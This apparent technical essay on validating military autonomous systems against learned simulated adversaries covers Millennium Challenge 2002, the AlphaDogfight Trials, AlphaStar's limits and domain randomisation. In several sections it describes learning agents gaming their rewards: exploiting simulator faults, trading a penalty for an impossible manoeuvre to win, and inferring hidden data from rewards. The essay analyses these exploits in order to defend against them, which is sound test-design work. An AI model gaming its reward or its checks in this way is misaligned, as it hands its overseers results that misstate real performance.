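All five questions are about what the adversary could do. Testers easily confuse this with what it would do, which is a separate judgement, especially when a tactic involves losses. Analysts can count the enemy's boats in a photograph, but they have to infer whether its commander would be willing to lose two of them, and that willingness can change overnight if the adversary learns of a particular weakness in blue. "They would never do that" is therefore a poor reason to strike a win from the record,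 though it can be a good reason to repair some other weakness first. The tester can record the judgement next to the finding on availability, with the analyst's name and reasons.

### Recording what intelligence does not know

Many of the answers will be uncertain because of inherent variability, lack of knowledge, or both. Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61 distinguishes between the two. For example, an enemy radar's detection range differs from night to night, which is inherent variability. Analysts may also not know its average range, and running the simulation more times does not reduce that lack of knowledge.

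A single number shows neither. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) includes the p-box, or probability box, as a tool for handling uncertainty. A p-box is a pair of probability curves that mark the lowest and highest probabilities consistent with what is known.

To continue the invented example, suppose the red boats can attack at night only if their radar detects the patrol boat at 6 kilometres. Analysts believe the radar's average range is between 5 and 8 kilometres, and its range each night follows a bell curve around that average with a standard deviation of 1 kilometre. The radar reaches 6 kilometres on 16% of nights if the true average is 5, and on 98% if it is 8. An accurate entry would therefore be "16% to 98%". A tester who enters the midpoint, 6.5 kilometres, gets 69%, which looks like knowledge of the enemy but results mostly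 from the choice of the midpoint.

Drawing a new average range between 5 and 8 kilometres for every run and reporting one overall win rate doesn't help either. If the enemy's radar is poor, it will be poor in every raid, so the overall rate describes a mixture of possible enemies, only one of which exists. It is better to test red at 5 and 8 kilometres, then at values in between, and report where the result changes. Here the night attack goes from usually impossible to usually possible when the average range passes 6 kilometres. The tester can then ask the intelligence agency for a measurement of the enemy's average range.

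The tester also needs to take care when combining separate estimated ranges, because the values may depend on each other. A longer-range radar, for example, may need a taller mast, which makes the boat easier to see. If the agent receives the most favourable value for everything, it may command a boat that nobody could build. The written description should note such links. It should also give each estimate's source and date, which Instruction 5000.61 already requires for a model's data, and the years for which the estimate is meant to hold.

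### Doctrine or capability

Testers who agree about the enemy's equipment can still disagree about how the red force should fight. Some would hold it to the adversary's known doctrine, the methods its forces teach and practise, while others would limit it only by the adversary's capabilities.

One argument for having red follow doctrine is that the test can be repeated. If red attacks last year's blue and this year's in the same way, the tester can attribute any change in the result to blue. Another is that analysts can compare a doctrinal attack with manuals, exercises and past battles, a referent that a newly invented tactic lacks. General Kernan, whose command ran Millennium Challenge 2002, described the conventional practice at a Pentagon briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). In an exercise, he said, both sides operate with defined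 doctrine, and assessors measure the troops against fixed tasks and standards. He said the opposing force in an experiment, by contrast, thinks freely but is "not unconstrained".

The argument for capability is that adversaries adapt. An enemy wrote its current doctrine before it met the new autonomous system, so the doctrine may not cover how to fight that system. Even Myers (2002), who was close to the official side as an analyst at Kernan's command, accepted this premise, arguing in *Millennium Challenge 2002* that new adversaries were unlikely to wait while US forces adapted.

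Poor repeatability is a weaker objection to a learned agent than to a human opponent. A human commander remembers the last game, but a tester can save a trained policy and run it unchanged against every later version of blue. The lack of a referent is a more serious problem. The five availability questions only partly make up for it, because they cover the parts of a strategy but not whether any real staff would combine them.

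Restricting red to doctrine also keeps it away from many of the untested conditions where it could benefit from simulator faults. A doctrinal opponent is therefore useful for comparing versions of blue, and a capability-limited one for finding weaknesses, as long as the tester scores them separately and examines the capability-limited opponent's wins more closely.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002 is the standard example in this dispute, usually cited as proof that organisers rig games when red fights freely. Both sides left accounts, which are more compatible than the story's reputation suggests. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes it as the largest joint experiment the United States had conducted, with more than 13,500 personnel. It was meant to assess whether a joint task force could carry out a concept called Rapid Decisive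 Operations. The command linked 42 simulations and combined them with live forces. The setting was Iran, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *War Game Raises Questions* (2002), but the enemy regime apparently behaved more like Iraq's. If so, red was a composite, and no single country's doctrine could have served as its referent.

Retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, who commanded red, gave his side in a report that the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). Red was far from unlimited. His team had to submit detailed evidence for every capability it wanted, and filters removed blue's ground truth from the workstations on which he followed his own units. To avoid interception, red sent its most sensitive messages by courier, and control towers used flashing lights where they would normally have used radio.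 (A simulator that delivered a courier's message as fast as a radio call would give red this security for nothing, so testers should check the delay.)

Van Riper, the red commander, struck first. Blue had issued an ultimatum that expired on 27 July, the United States had publicly adopted a policy of pre-emption, and a second group of amphibious ships was entering the Gulf. He argues that red had no other option. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) reports that red defeated the naval battle group in ten minutes, launching attacks from commercial ships and by other unconventional means.

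Accounts differ on how many ships red sank. A retired naval officer with 30 years in surface warfare reviewed the simulation's results and judged that blue's losses included major warships and four amphibious ships. The group controlling the exercise ruled that blue had lost four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper reports that the controllers reached their ruling by working backwards from the "minimal ships needed" for blue to carry on.

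The simulation did help red in at least one way. The staff later discovered that a fault in the links between the simulations had stopped blue's missiles from shooting down missiles that red launched from aircraft. When the naval expert recounted without any hits by air-launched missiles, blue's losses fell by one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. Removing every such hit favoured blue, since real defences would probably have let some missiles through. The recount is good evidence that this fault did not decide the battle, but it left the rest of the battle unchanged, did not cover undiscovered faults, and comes from the report of a party to the dispute.

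Other errors favoured blue. The simulation did not properly model a system meant to protect red's air-defence missiles, which left them more vulnerable to guided weapons. The scenario was set in 2007, but blue fired a type of interceptor whose first 50 would not exist until 2008. Van Riper concluded that nobody should infer anything from blue's apparent success against ballistic missiles.

The organisers' restrictions affected the outcome more than these faults did. Red could not start a major attack between nine in the evening and nine in the morning, because blue lacked the staff to play around the clock. One version of the night rules allowed blue's ground forces to start a fight but red's only to defend themselves. From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave instructions directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Controllers ordered red to switch on some of its air-defence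 radars so that blue could strike them. They later scripted the surrender of two islands because blue could not assemble enough force to attack all four.

Van Riper announced that red would use sarin if blue invaded its mainland. The exercise director refused, saying that this did not fit the "persona" written for red's commander. Van Riper replied that the persona explicitly included it. When his staff asked again, the controllers refused, this time because blue's response would have required a higher level of secrecy than the exercise allowed. Neither refusal was based on a finding that red lacked chemical weapons. A test can leave them out for good practical reasons, but its results then apply only to an enemy that doesn't use them.

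Kernan's defence was mainly practical. At the briefing he pointed out that controllers can reset a simulated ship at once but not live troops, and that the services needed some of their equipment back for operations after the September 11 attacks. In a real crisis a commander would take as long as necessary to prepare, but an exercise has an end date. These are sound reasons to restart a game after an early defeat, but they do not make the scripted part evidence, and the command later acknowledged that the scripting had ensured a blue victory.

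Van Riper and Kernan also partly agreed about two of the ideas under test, effects-based operations (the coordinated use of military and non-military pressure) and operational net assessment (a broad analysis of the enemy as a system). Van Riper saw no demonstrated benefit from either. Kernan thought both were sound, but he told reporters that effects-based operations were not ready to go forward and that the tools for operational net assessment did not exist yet.

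In the dispute over doctrine, it matters most that red's attack was not entirely out of character. Nearly two weeks before the strike, blue's intelligence summary noted that red appeared to be training to hit a valuable US ship with missiles launched almost simultaneously from aircraft and from the surface. Blue's database also described red's unusual way of communicating. Even so, the controllers who worked out the effects of blue's attacks assumed at first that red would switch to mobile and satellite phones once its main network was gone, as Americans might have done. Better knowledge of this enemy's habits would have made it possible to predict much of what a free-playing red then did.

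A human staff devised the strike without millions of practice games, so it does better on the discovery question than most learned strategies would. But red carried it out only once, under one commander, and nobody knows how often it would have worked. A tester with a learned agent can repeat the attack as often as necessary. The tester can also log the date and reason for each restriction, so that wins and losses before and after a rule change are counted separately.

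## Limiting what the simulated opponent can see and do

A written description of the adversary has no effect on a red agent until the software enforces it, so the agent's developers have to turn the description into limits on what the agent can observe and do. The AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, in which a learned agent beat an experienced fighter pilot, had few such limits, which makes the result hard to interpret.

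### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the AlphaDogfight Trials to prepare for Air Combat Evolution, a programme meant to build pilots' trust in aircraft that fight autonomously. It picked eight teams, ranging from small companies to Lockheed Martin, to write software for one-on-one, guns-only dogfights. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulation and the practice opponents (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*). The first event, in November 2019, used simulated F-15s, and the later ones used F-16s (Trevithick, 2020, *AI Claims "Flawless Victory" Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight*).

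The simulation used in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials was based on JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft moves in response to its controls. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023), Lockheed Martin's agent received its own position, motion, attitude (which way the aircraft is pointing and banking), fuel and health. It also received the opponent's position, velocity, attitude, rates of rotation and remaining health, all without modelled sensor noise. It could send new settings for the control surfaces and throttle 50 times per simulated second.

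Neither aircraft fired any shells. An agent did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide that extended from the agent's nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

(3000 − d) / 2500,

which falls from 1 at 500 feet to 0 at 3,000. Pressman (2020), in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won*, describes the weapon as "essentially a laser beam". An aircraft could also lose by descending below 1,000 feet.

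The finals took place online from 18 to 20 August. Heron Systems, a company with 30 employees, beat Lockheed Martin's agent by 16 kills to 4. Its agent then fought a pilot with the call sign "Banger", a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, five times from neutral starting positions at different altitudes and won every time. Most of the fights ended quickly, as the aircraft first passed each other. In the fifth, Banger survived the early passes by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the fight, but the agent eventually caught him.

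Heron's agent relied on forward gun attacks. The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) reports that it turned straight towards its opponent, fired head-on, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. American pilots normally have to stay 500 feet apart in training and may not attack head-on. A US Navy F/A-18 pilot who analysed the fights for The War Zone estimated that a head-on pass leaves about three seconds to aim, shoot and avoid the other aircraft. He counted 15 valid gun attacks by the agent and none by Banger.

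### Better tactics, better information or an artifact

The agent may have won because it had better tactics. The Navy pilot admired how efficiently the agent managed its speed and altitude, and thought few pilots would be used to a head-on gun attack because the training rules forbid it. Banger also lasted longer once he changed his approach, which suggests that the attack worked partly because it surprised him. A real adversary could exploit the same gap in pilots' training if it could aim well enough in three seconds.

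The second explanation is the information the agents received. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that the top agents had "perfect state information", which they call unrealistic. Hunt, in *Welcome to the future of air combat*, argues that the agent could not have known its opponent's location so precisely in a real aircraft, where it could not see perfectly in every direction. But APL had designed Banger's virtual-reality display to match the information the agent received. It showed him the target's range, closing speed and relative altitude, along with an enlarged stick drawing of the enemy aircraft. He therefore had better information than he would have had in a real cockpit, though he had to read it from a display while flying, whereas the agent took in every number at once.

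A higher control rate isn't necessarily an advantage. A Heron engineer told Aviation Today (2020) that the company's agent issued commands about 10 times a second, while most competitors' agents seemed to issue about 50. He thought the lower rate had helped because it forced the agent to choose a path that would keep the opponent in the cone for the next few seconds. The agent could still have reacted faster than a person, since its command rate doesn't determine how soon it first responds.

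DARPA's programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, raised a third possibility, that the agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered, and said he had seen "some peculiar behaviors", according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020). He didn't identify an artifact, but the scoring rules are one candidate. Pope and colleagues describe two ways for an aircraft to lose health: enemy fire and flying too low. If collisions and flying debris did no damage, a head-on pass was much safer in the simulator than in the air. The gun also hit instantly, so there was no need to aim ahead of the target.

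Lockheed Martin's agent had a different design from Heron's and sent commands five times as often, yet Pope and colleagues report that it also beat a weapons instructor course graduate 5–0, again with aggressive shots from head-on and from the side. This makes it less likely that Heron's agent won because of a fault peculiar to its own software. The machines' advantage probably came from something any well-trained agent could use in that simulator, such as better tactics, exact information or a fault in the shared environment.

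The explanations also depend on one another. Charging an opponent head-on may be an excellent tactic for an agent with exact information and an instant gun but a terrible one for an agent with neither. Separating these effects would require rerunning the match with noisy tracks, shells that take time to arrive, and a penalty for collisions. Neither DeMay and colleagues nor Pope and colleagues report doing so, although the APL article draws on a restricted report to DARPA that may contain more.

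Five fights also can't show how large the agent's advantage was. Even if the fights were independent, an agent that won only 55% of the time would win five in a row about 5% of the time, and these fights all involved one pilot who was learning as he went. Javorsek nevertheless wrote in 2021 slides, published by the defence industry association NDIA, that the competition "proves AI outperforms human in aspects of air combat". The claim is fair for simulated combat under these rules. Evidence about real combat came only later, when learned agents flew a real aircraft. That aircraft fought its first AI-controlled dogfight in September 2023, according to Fortune (2024).

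### Replacing ground truth with a sensor picture

Red's developers can prevent this ambiguity in a test by listing every input to the agent's policy and tracing each one to a sensor in the validated threat description. The table does this for the main inputs in the dogfight trials, assuming red represents a crewed fighter.

| Input in the trials | Real source | What red should receive |
|---|---|---|
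| Own speed, attitude and fuel | Cockpit instruments | Nearly the same values, with instrument error |
| Opponent's position and velocity | Radar, infrared sensor or the pilot's eyes | A track with noise, delay and gaps |
| Opponent's attitude and rotation | The pilot's eyes, at short range | A rough estimate while the opponent is in view |
| Opponent's remaining health | Visible smoke or missing parts | Nothing until damage is visible |

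A track is a sensor system's running estimate of where something is and how it is moving. The simulator can build one in stages. It first checks whether the target is within the sensor's range and field of view and whether terrain blocks the line of sight. It then determines at random whether the sensor detects the target on this sweep. If so, it adds measurement error, delays the result by the real system's processing time, and passes it to tracking software. When detections stop, the tracking software can extrapolate for a few seconds and then has to drop the track.

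Developers should add error to the quantities the sensor measures, such as distance and direction. A radar usually measures distance much more accurately than direction. A direction error of half a degree shifts a target's apparent position sideways by 87 metres at a range of 10 kilometres, but by only 9 metres at one kilometre. Adding the same random error to every map coordinate would leave out this effect of range, and red could learn to rely far too much on distant tracks.

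The errors also need to persist. If the simulator adds an independent error of 20 metres to each of 50 readings per second, a policy with memory can learn to average the readings. For a target whose motion is predictable, this reduces the error to 20/√50, or about 3 metres, within a second. Real sensors often have persistent errors that averaging doesn't remove, such as the error from a misaligned antenna that points half a degree to the left all day. Developers can draw the persistent part of the error once per run and add the rapidly changing part to it.

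Derived quantities can give red ground truth that its simulated sensors would not. Pope and colleagues tried giving their agent additional values calculated from the simulation's state, such as the opponent's position in polar coordinates. In a test with simulated sensors, the developers have to calculate such values from red's track. If they calculate closing speed from the true positions instead, red can use it to correct its other, noisy estimates.

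Pope and colleagues found that their agent sometimes won a scenario on one type of graphics processor and lost the same scenario on another, because its network's outputs differed by about a millionth and the differences grew over thousands of steps. They therefore truncated the inputs to six decimal places and the actions to two. The differences could turn losses into wins as easily as wins into losses, so the agent's overall win rate may not have depended on such precision. Still, the finding is a reason to round red's inputs to what a real instrument can resolve.

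To check the finished interface, the tester pauses a run and moves an undetected blue unit to another place where red still could not detect it. The tester then compares red's inputs from before and after the move, which should be identical in every digit. Any difference means the interface is giving red information about a unit it has not detected.

### What a delay costs

The effect of a delay is easy to calculate for a gun attack. Suppose red predicts its target's path from the last observation, and the target then accelerates sideways at 9 g, nine times the acceleration of gravity, or about 88 metres per second squared. After t seconds it is

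½ × 88.3 × t²

metres from its predicted position. That is 2.8 metres after a quarter of a second and 11 metres after half a second. An F-16's wings span about 10 metres, so an error of 11 metres takes a shot aimed at the middle of the aircraft well past the wingtip. The calculation gives an upper limit, because a real aircraft needs time to roll and build up to 9 g, and a target that was already turning steadily is easier to predict.

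The dogfight trials' scoring rules used a cone that extended one degree to each side of the aircraft's nose, so its radius was about 2.7 metres at 500 feet and 10.6 metres at 2,000 feet. A quarter-second delay would therefore have spoiled only shots at nearly the minimum distance. A half-second delay could have spoiled shots out to about 2,070 feet, including all the most damaging ones.

The same delay adds much more to the miss with a real gun, because the target also moves while the shell is in flight. If a shell takes half a second to arrive, an unpredicted 9 g turn causes an 11-metre miss even with current information. If the information is a quarter of a second old, the target has had 0.75 seconds to move and the miss grows to 25 metres. The delay adds 14 metres, compared with 2.8 metres for a gun that hits instantly. A tester who tested sensor delays with an instant gun would wrongly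 conclude that they hardly matter.

### Limiting actions

Red's actions need limits as well as what it sees, because it could otherwise act on even restricted information in ways that no crew could. These limits cover reaction time, control rate, physical strain and communication, and each comes from a different part of the adversary.

Reaction time is the gap between an event and red's first response to it, and control rate is how often red can change its commands after that. An agent that acts 10 times a second can still respond within a tenth of a second, faster than a pilot can notice a turn and move the stick. Developers can impose a reaction time by delaying the policy's observations or its commands, but should not count the same delay twice. If the sensor model already includes the time an operator needs to recognise a contact, the action model should add only the time needed to decide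 and respond.

The limit on acceleration depends on whether the aircraft has a crew. In the last fight of the trials, both aircraft turned at 9 g for a prolonged period, but Banger was sitting in a chair and felt none of it. The Navy pilot recalls that after holding 9 g for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge, he went home and took a nap. A simulator could represent this fatigue with a tolerance level that falls during hard turns and recovers slowly, so that red can't repeat its hardest turn indefinitely. If the adversary's aircraft has no crew, red should be free to turn as hard as the airframe allows, because imposing human limits would make blue look safer than it is.

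Communication limits matter most when one policy controls several units. If a single network receives every unit's observations and commands all the units, they in effect share information with no delay, jamming or misunderstanding. A more realistic design gives each unit its own copy of the policy, which receives only that unit's tracks and the messages that reach it through the communications model. In the invented harbour example, the southern boat would then know that the patrol boat had turned only if its own lookout saw the turn or it received a message about it.

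The software should enforce these limits outside the policy, after the policy has chosen an action and before the simulator carries it out. *Runtime Action Interference for AI Control of AlphaStar in StarCraft II* (2026) examines this stage and points out that opponents face the actions that remain after rate limits and queues are applied, not those the policy proposed. The tester should therefore log both the proposed and the executed actions. The limits also need to apply during training. A policy trained without a half-second delay will fight badly when it first encounters one, and blue will get credit for beating an opponent that had never practised under those restrictions.

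A penalty in the reward is a poor substitute for a hard limit. If red loses one point for an impossible 12 g turn but gains ten for winning the fight with it, red will learn to make the turn.

### AlphaStar's limits and the objections to them

The best-documented attempt to give a learned agent human-like limits involved AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the video game StarCraft II, which beat two professional players 5–0 each in December 2018. According to DeepMind (2019), AlphaStar received a list of units and their properties instead of a screen image. In those matches, it could view the whole map at once, except for what the game hides from every player. DeepMind had capped its speed and stated that it played about as fast as a human.

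Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found from the recorded commands of one match that AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute and its opponent, MaNa, averaged 270. MaNa was also faster over his best five seconds, at a rate of 615 actions per minute against AlphaStar's 495. But MaNa reached that speed early in the game by switching back and forth between groups of units, which achieved little. AlphaStar reached its peaks in battle, where every command was precise and useful. In 15 recorded matches between professionals, Korzekwa found combat peaks of mostly 200 to 350 actions per minute and none that he could confidently place above 450. AlphaStar's peak was almost 500 even in its slowest win against MaNa.

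He concluded that speed substantially influenced the result, though he judged by eye which moments counted as combat. In a sixth match, AlphaStar had to move a camera around the map as people do, and it lost to MaNa. The loss is weak evidence that the wide view decided the earlier matches, because this version had also trained for less time and MaNa had found a blunder he could provoke repeatedly.

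DeepMind set tighter limits on the version of AlphaStar that Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. It had to use the game's camera and could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. It took about 0.11 seconds to process an observation and act. It also decided in advance when to look next, on average 0.37 seconds later, so it could react late to surprises. It was still rated above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

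AlphaStar still had some advantages. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that it could choose targets outside the camera view more accurately than people can and could select any set of units directly. A professional player who reviewed its play thought it did not seem to exploit these abilities. Rock Paper Shotgun objected that comparing action counts ignores how many of a human player's actions are wasted repeats. *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (2020) reports the broader argument that perfect fairness is impossible because people and programs use such different interfaces.

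Red should be as fast as the particular adversary it represents, even if that is much faster or slower than blue, because a military test doesn't need to be fair to both sides. Korzekwa's measurement problem still applies, since an average rate can conceal short bursts of control that no crew could achieve. The tester therefore has to set a limit that covers the few seconds that decide an engagement, and base it on how crews perform the same task under pressure.

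Vinyals and colleagues also report that AlphaStar became weaker when they raised its action limit and when they lowered it a lot. They suggest that with more actions available, the agent may have spent its training refining its control of individual units instead of learning varied strategies. If the same happens to a red agent, allowing it superhuman control could make it both unrealistic and less useful for finding weaknesses in blue.

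### Leaks outside the list of sensors

Some information reaches red without passing through a simulated sensor. In the harbour example, suppose the navy anchors two decoys that look exactly like the patrol boat on radar. The simulator numbers objects in the order it creates them, so the patrol boat is always number 1 and the decoys are 2 and 3. If the interface sends these numbers to red, or lists the contacts in that order, red will learn to ignore the decoys. The navy will then conclude that decoys don't work. Developers can prevent this by shuffling the list and letting red's own tracking software assign the numbers. A contact that disappears and comes back should normally get a new number, because red could use the old one to recognise the vessel.

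The length of the list can reveal how many blue units exist, including those red hasn't found. A countdown to the end of the run lets red work out when it can safely sacrifice everything it has left. Either input can be appropriate in some tests, since an adversary may know the size of blue's force or have a deadline of its own, but each needs a source in the threat description, like any other input.

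Rewards can also reveal hidden information. Lockheed Martin's developers rewarded their agent for pointing at the opponent and approaching from behind, and they calculated those rewards from the true positions. A policy can infer those positions from the reward during a fight only if it receives the reward as an input, but some learning methods do feed the previous reward back into the policy. If red earns points for getting closer to a submarine that it can't detect, it can then search for the submarine by turning whenever the points stop rising. The same problem arises if red keeps learning during the test.

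A reward can teach the policy where things usually are, even if the policy never observes it. If the submarine starts in one of the same three places in every training run, red will learn to check those places, and will seem better at searching than it is until the submarine starts somewhere else. Varying the hidden positions over the whole range that the real adversary would consider possible removes this advantage.

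Many training methods deliberately give hidden information to a critic, the part of the learning software that produces an estimate to compare with each result. AlphaStar's critic received the opponent's observations as well as its own side's. In a simplified experiment, agents trained with this information won 82% of their games against fixed opponents, compared with 22% for agents trained without it. The playing agent never received the opponent's observations, and DeepMind removed the critic after training.

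This is usually harmless, and the mathematics shows why. Let h stand for everything that red has observed so far, s for the full state of the simulation, and b(s) for the critic's estimate before red acts. Training subtracts b(s) from the actual result when it updates the policy π. The average effect of that subtraction, over all the actions a that red might choose, is

Σₐ π(a|h) ∇log π(a|h) b(s) = b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a|h) = b(s) ∇1 = 0,

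where ∇ is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters has the most effect. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the critic's knowledge cannot favour any action on average. It only makes the updates less noisy. Many methods, including AlphaStar's, also use the critic's estimates of later positions in place of results that training has not yet seen. Mistakes in those estimates can mislead the policy, but they still don't give it a new input.

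The protection disappears if red uses the critic during a test, for example to compare possible moves. A critic that has access to blue's internal state can also steer training towards a weakness that few real enemies would discover. Checks on the policy's inputs won't reveal this, so the tester still has to ask whether a real enemy would be likely to discover each winning tactic.

Some developers first train a teacher agent that sees everything, then train a student agent with realistic sensors to imitate it. This carries the opposite risk, that the opponent will be too weak. The teacher never sends out scouts because it already knows where everyone is, so the student doesn't learn to scout either. Blue then faces an opponent that advances as if it could see everything and loses because it lacks information that a real enemy would have looked for.

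## Training so that simulator faults do not pay

Realistic sensors and reaction times do not correct errors in the simulator's physics. In the invented harbour example, a red boat limited to a real crew's steering speed could still jump the boom between two collision checks. Developers can change the training in several ways so that such a tactic no longer earns the highest reward. Each method works only against some kinds of fault, and most also make red less likely to find surprising tactics that would work in reality.

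### Repairing the fault and retraining

When developers know what should have happened, they can repair the simulator. In the boom example, the collision code would check whether the boat's path since the last check crossed the boom, instead of checking only its current position.

They then have to retrain red, because the old policy would still charge at the boom in the repaired simulator and crash into it, and blue would get credit for the win. Continuing from the old policy takes less training than starting again, but that policy may almost never try another route, so it is worth training at least one new agent from scratch.

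Repairs remove only the faults that somebody has noticed, and the next round of training may expose others. Two repairs were enough for Sims's virtual creatures, but a change can open new loopholes, as happened in Traveller. If successive rounds turn up six new faults, then two, then none, the ones that are easy to find are probably gone. Harder ones may remain undiscovered, as box surfing did for a long time in hide-and-seek.

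To repair a fault in the simulator, programmers also need to know the correct value. In the harbour example they have none to enter, because nobody knows how well a ferry's wake hides a small boat from radar.

### Varying doubtful features at random

If developers don't know the right value, they can vary it so that red can't rely on any single one. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, developed this method for small robots whose controllers he evolved in simulation. He modelled only the interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the task required. Everything else in the simulation was filler with no basis in reality, and he varied it widely from trial to trial so that a controller relying on it would fail in some trials. He also varied the modelled interactions slightly, by roughly as much as he thought the model might be wrong,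 so that controllers would evolve to tolerate its errors.

In one experiment, a robot less than 6 centimetres across had to drive down a corridor, pass a light on one side, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. Jakobi's simulation contained no junction. Once the robot had driven far enough, the program rotated it 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of a second corridor. This left a solid wall behind the robot, where a real maze would have an opening. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest, so successful controllers could not rely on them. He also varied the corridor's width between 13 and 23 centimetres.

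The simulation took about 300 lines of code. A controller evolved in it made the correct turn in 60 consecutive trials on a real robot, including 20 in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulation. Evolving the controller took about four hours on a workstation and would have taken more than 17 months on a real robot. The trials tested only one controller on one simple task, but they show that a crude simulation can produce behaviour that works in reality.

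Jakobi concluded that developers should change the noise level between trials, because controllers can depend on noise that is present in every trial, even if it changes from moment to moment. *Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) reported earlier experiments in which some simulations had more sensor noise than the real robot. Some controllers evolved to use the extra noise and failed badly on the real robot. In the harbour, developers would draw the strength of the ferry's wake and the radar's noise level once per run.

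Robotics researchers now call this approach domain randomisation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, trained an object detector entirely on simulated images with unrealistic random textures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. They reasoned that, with enough variety in training, the real world might look like "just another variation". *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, writes the training objective as

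max over θ of E[ J(π_θ; ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p,

where ξ is one setting of the simulator's doubtful features, p is the distribution from which developers draw the settings, and J is the expected reward of the policy π_θ, with parameters θ, in that setting.

Recent results on robots support the method, though none involves an armed opponent. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested five randomised features on real robots. Varying the camera position and table height helped more than varying the background, lighting or clutter, and varying all five worked best. In *VLK* (2026), randomised lighting and camera settings raised a humanoid robot's walking success from 41% to 90%. But both rates were measured in simulation, with lighting and camera settings again varied, so they provide little evidence about faults that the developers didn't vary.

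*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* also found that changing the scene at every video frame worked better than changing it once per run, which seems to contradict Jakobi. This may be because robot policies of this type usually learn by imitating demonstrations, so they have little opportunity to discover that a particular kind of noise leads to more reward. A red agent trained by trial and error does have that opportunity, so Jakobi's warning is more relevant to it.

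Somebody also has to choose the ranges, which *Point Bridge* (2026) says often takes careful tuning and a lot of human effort. *Physical AI* describes an automatic method that widens each range once the policy performs well enough within the current one. A military developer should cap that widening at the limits of the intelligence estimate, because red's success is not evidence of what the enemy's radar can do. Wider ranges also have drawbacks. *Physics Filtering Favors the Generalization of Robot Learning* (2026) says that randomisation seeks good average performance, which sacrifices accuracy in any one setting, and that training often needs substantial computing power.

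*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, concludes that randomisation can reduce every kind of gap between simulation and reality. But developers have to think of the right feature to vary, and few would think of the interval between collision checks. Routinely varying the simulator's time step would help. A boat travelling at 20 metres per second spends a quarter of a second inside a boom five metres thick. If it arrives at a random moment between checks, it gets through 75% of the time with checks every second, 50% with checks every half second, and never with checks every quarter second.

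### How often a fault has to appear

The following invented numbers show when randomisation makes an exploit unprofitable. An exploit wins 90% of runs when a fault is present and 20% when it is absent. An honest tactic wins 60% either way. If the fault is present in a fraction p of training runs, the exploit does better on average when

0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) > 0.6,

which requires p to exceed 4/7, or about 57%. If developers include the fault in half of the runs, the exploit averages 55% and training favours the honest tactic.

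This assumes that red has to choose one tactic without knowing whether the fault is present. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) notes that developers can train policies with memory, which can adapt to the simulator they are in. If red can detect the fault early in a run, it can use the exploit when the fault is present and the honest tactic otherwise. Its win rate is then 0.9p + 0.6(1 − p), which is above 60% whenever p is above zero and reaches 75% when p is one half. Even if checking for the fault lowers red's win rate by 5 percentage points in every run, red still wins more than 60% overall when the fault appears in more than a sixth of runs. Developers should therefore compare red's win rates with and without the fault, because an average would not show that red changes tactics.

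Randomisation can also remove a tactic that works. Suppose the 90% tactic is following the ferry, and the doubtful feature is whether the ferry's wake hides a small boat. If real wakes hide boats, the tactic would win 90% of real raids, but red will have learned to avoid it because the wake was weak in half of its training runs. To keep such tactics, developers can train one extra agent with the wake fixed at its strongest plausible value and another with the wake fixed at its weakest.

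Theory is of little help in setting p. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization of a Cart-Pole System* (2026), the known mathematical limits on how much performance a randomised policy can lose in reality assume, at a minimum, a finite set of possible actions. A boat's rudder can take any angle within its range, so those limits don't apply to it directly.

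### Training for the worst of several simulators

Developers can avoid choosing p by judging each policy on its worst result. With several simulators numbered k, the objective becomes

max over π of min over k of J_k(π).

In the same example, one simulator contains the fault and another does not. The exploit's worst result is 20% and the honest tactic's is 60%, so judging tactics by their worst result favors the honest one, however common the fault is. A red agent that detects the fault and switches tactics gains nothing, because its worst result is still 60%, or less if detecting the fault hurts its performance.

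The developers have to connect red to every simulator and run every candidate policy in all of them. The simulators also need to be independent. If two programs use the same missile tables, any error in the tables will appear in both, and comparing their results won't reveal it.

There is little direct evidence for this method. Eaton (2016), in *Bridging the Reality Gap*, used two simulators to evolve whole-body movements for the Nao, a small humanoid robot, but this task is very different from combat. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* reports that adversarial training, a related method in which an opponent makes the simulated conditions harder, can reduce errors in how a simulator represents movement, sensing and motors.

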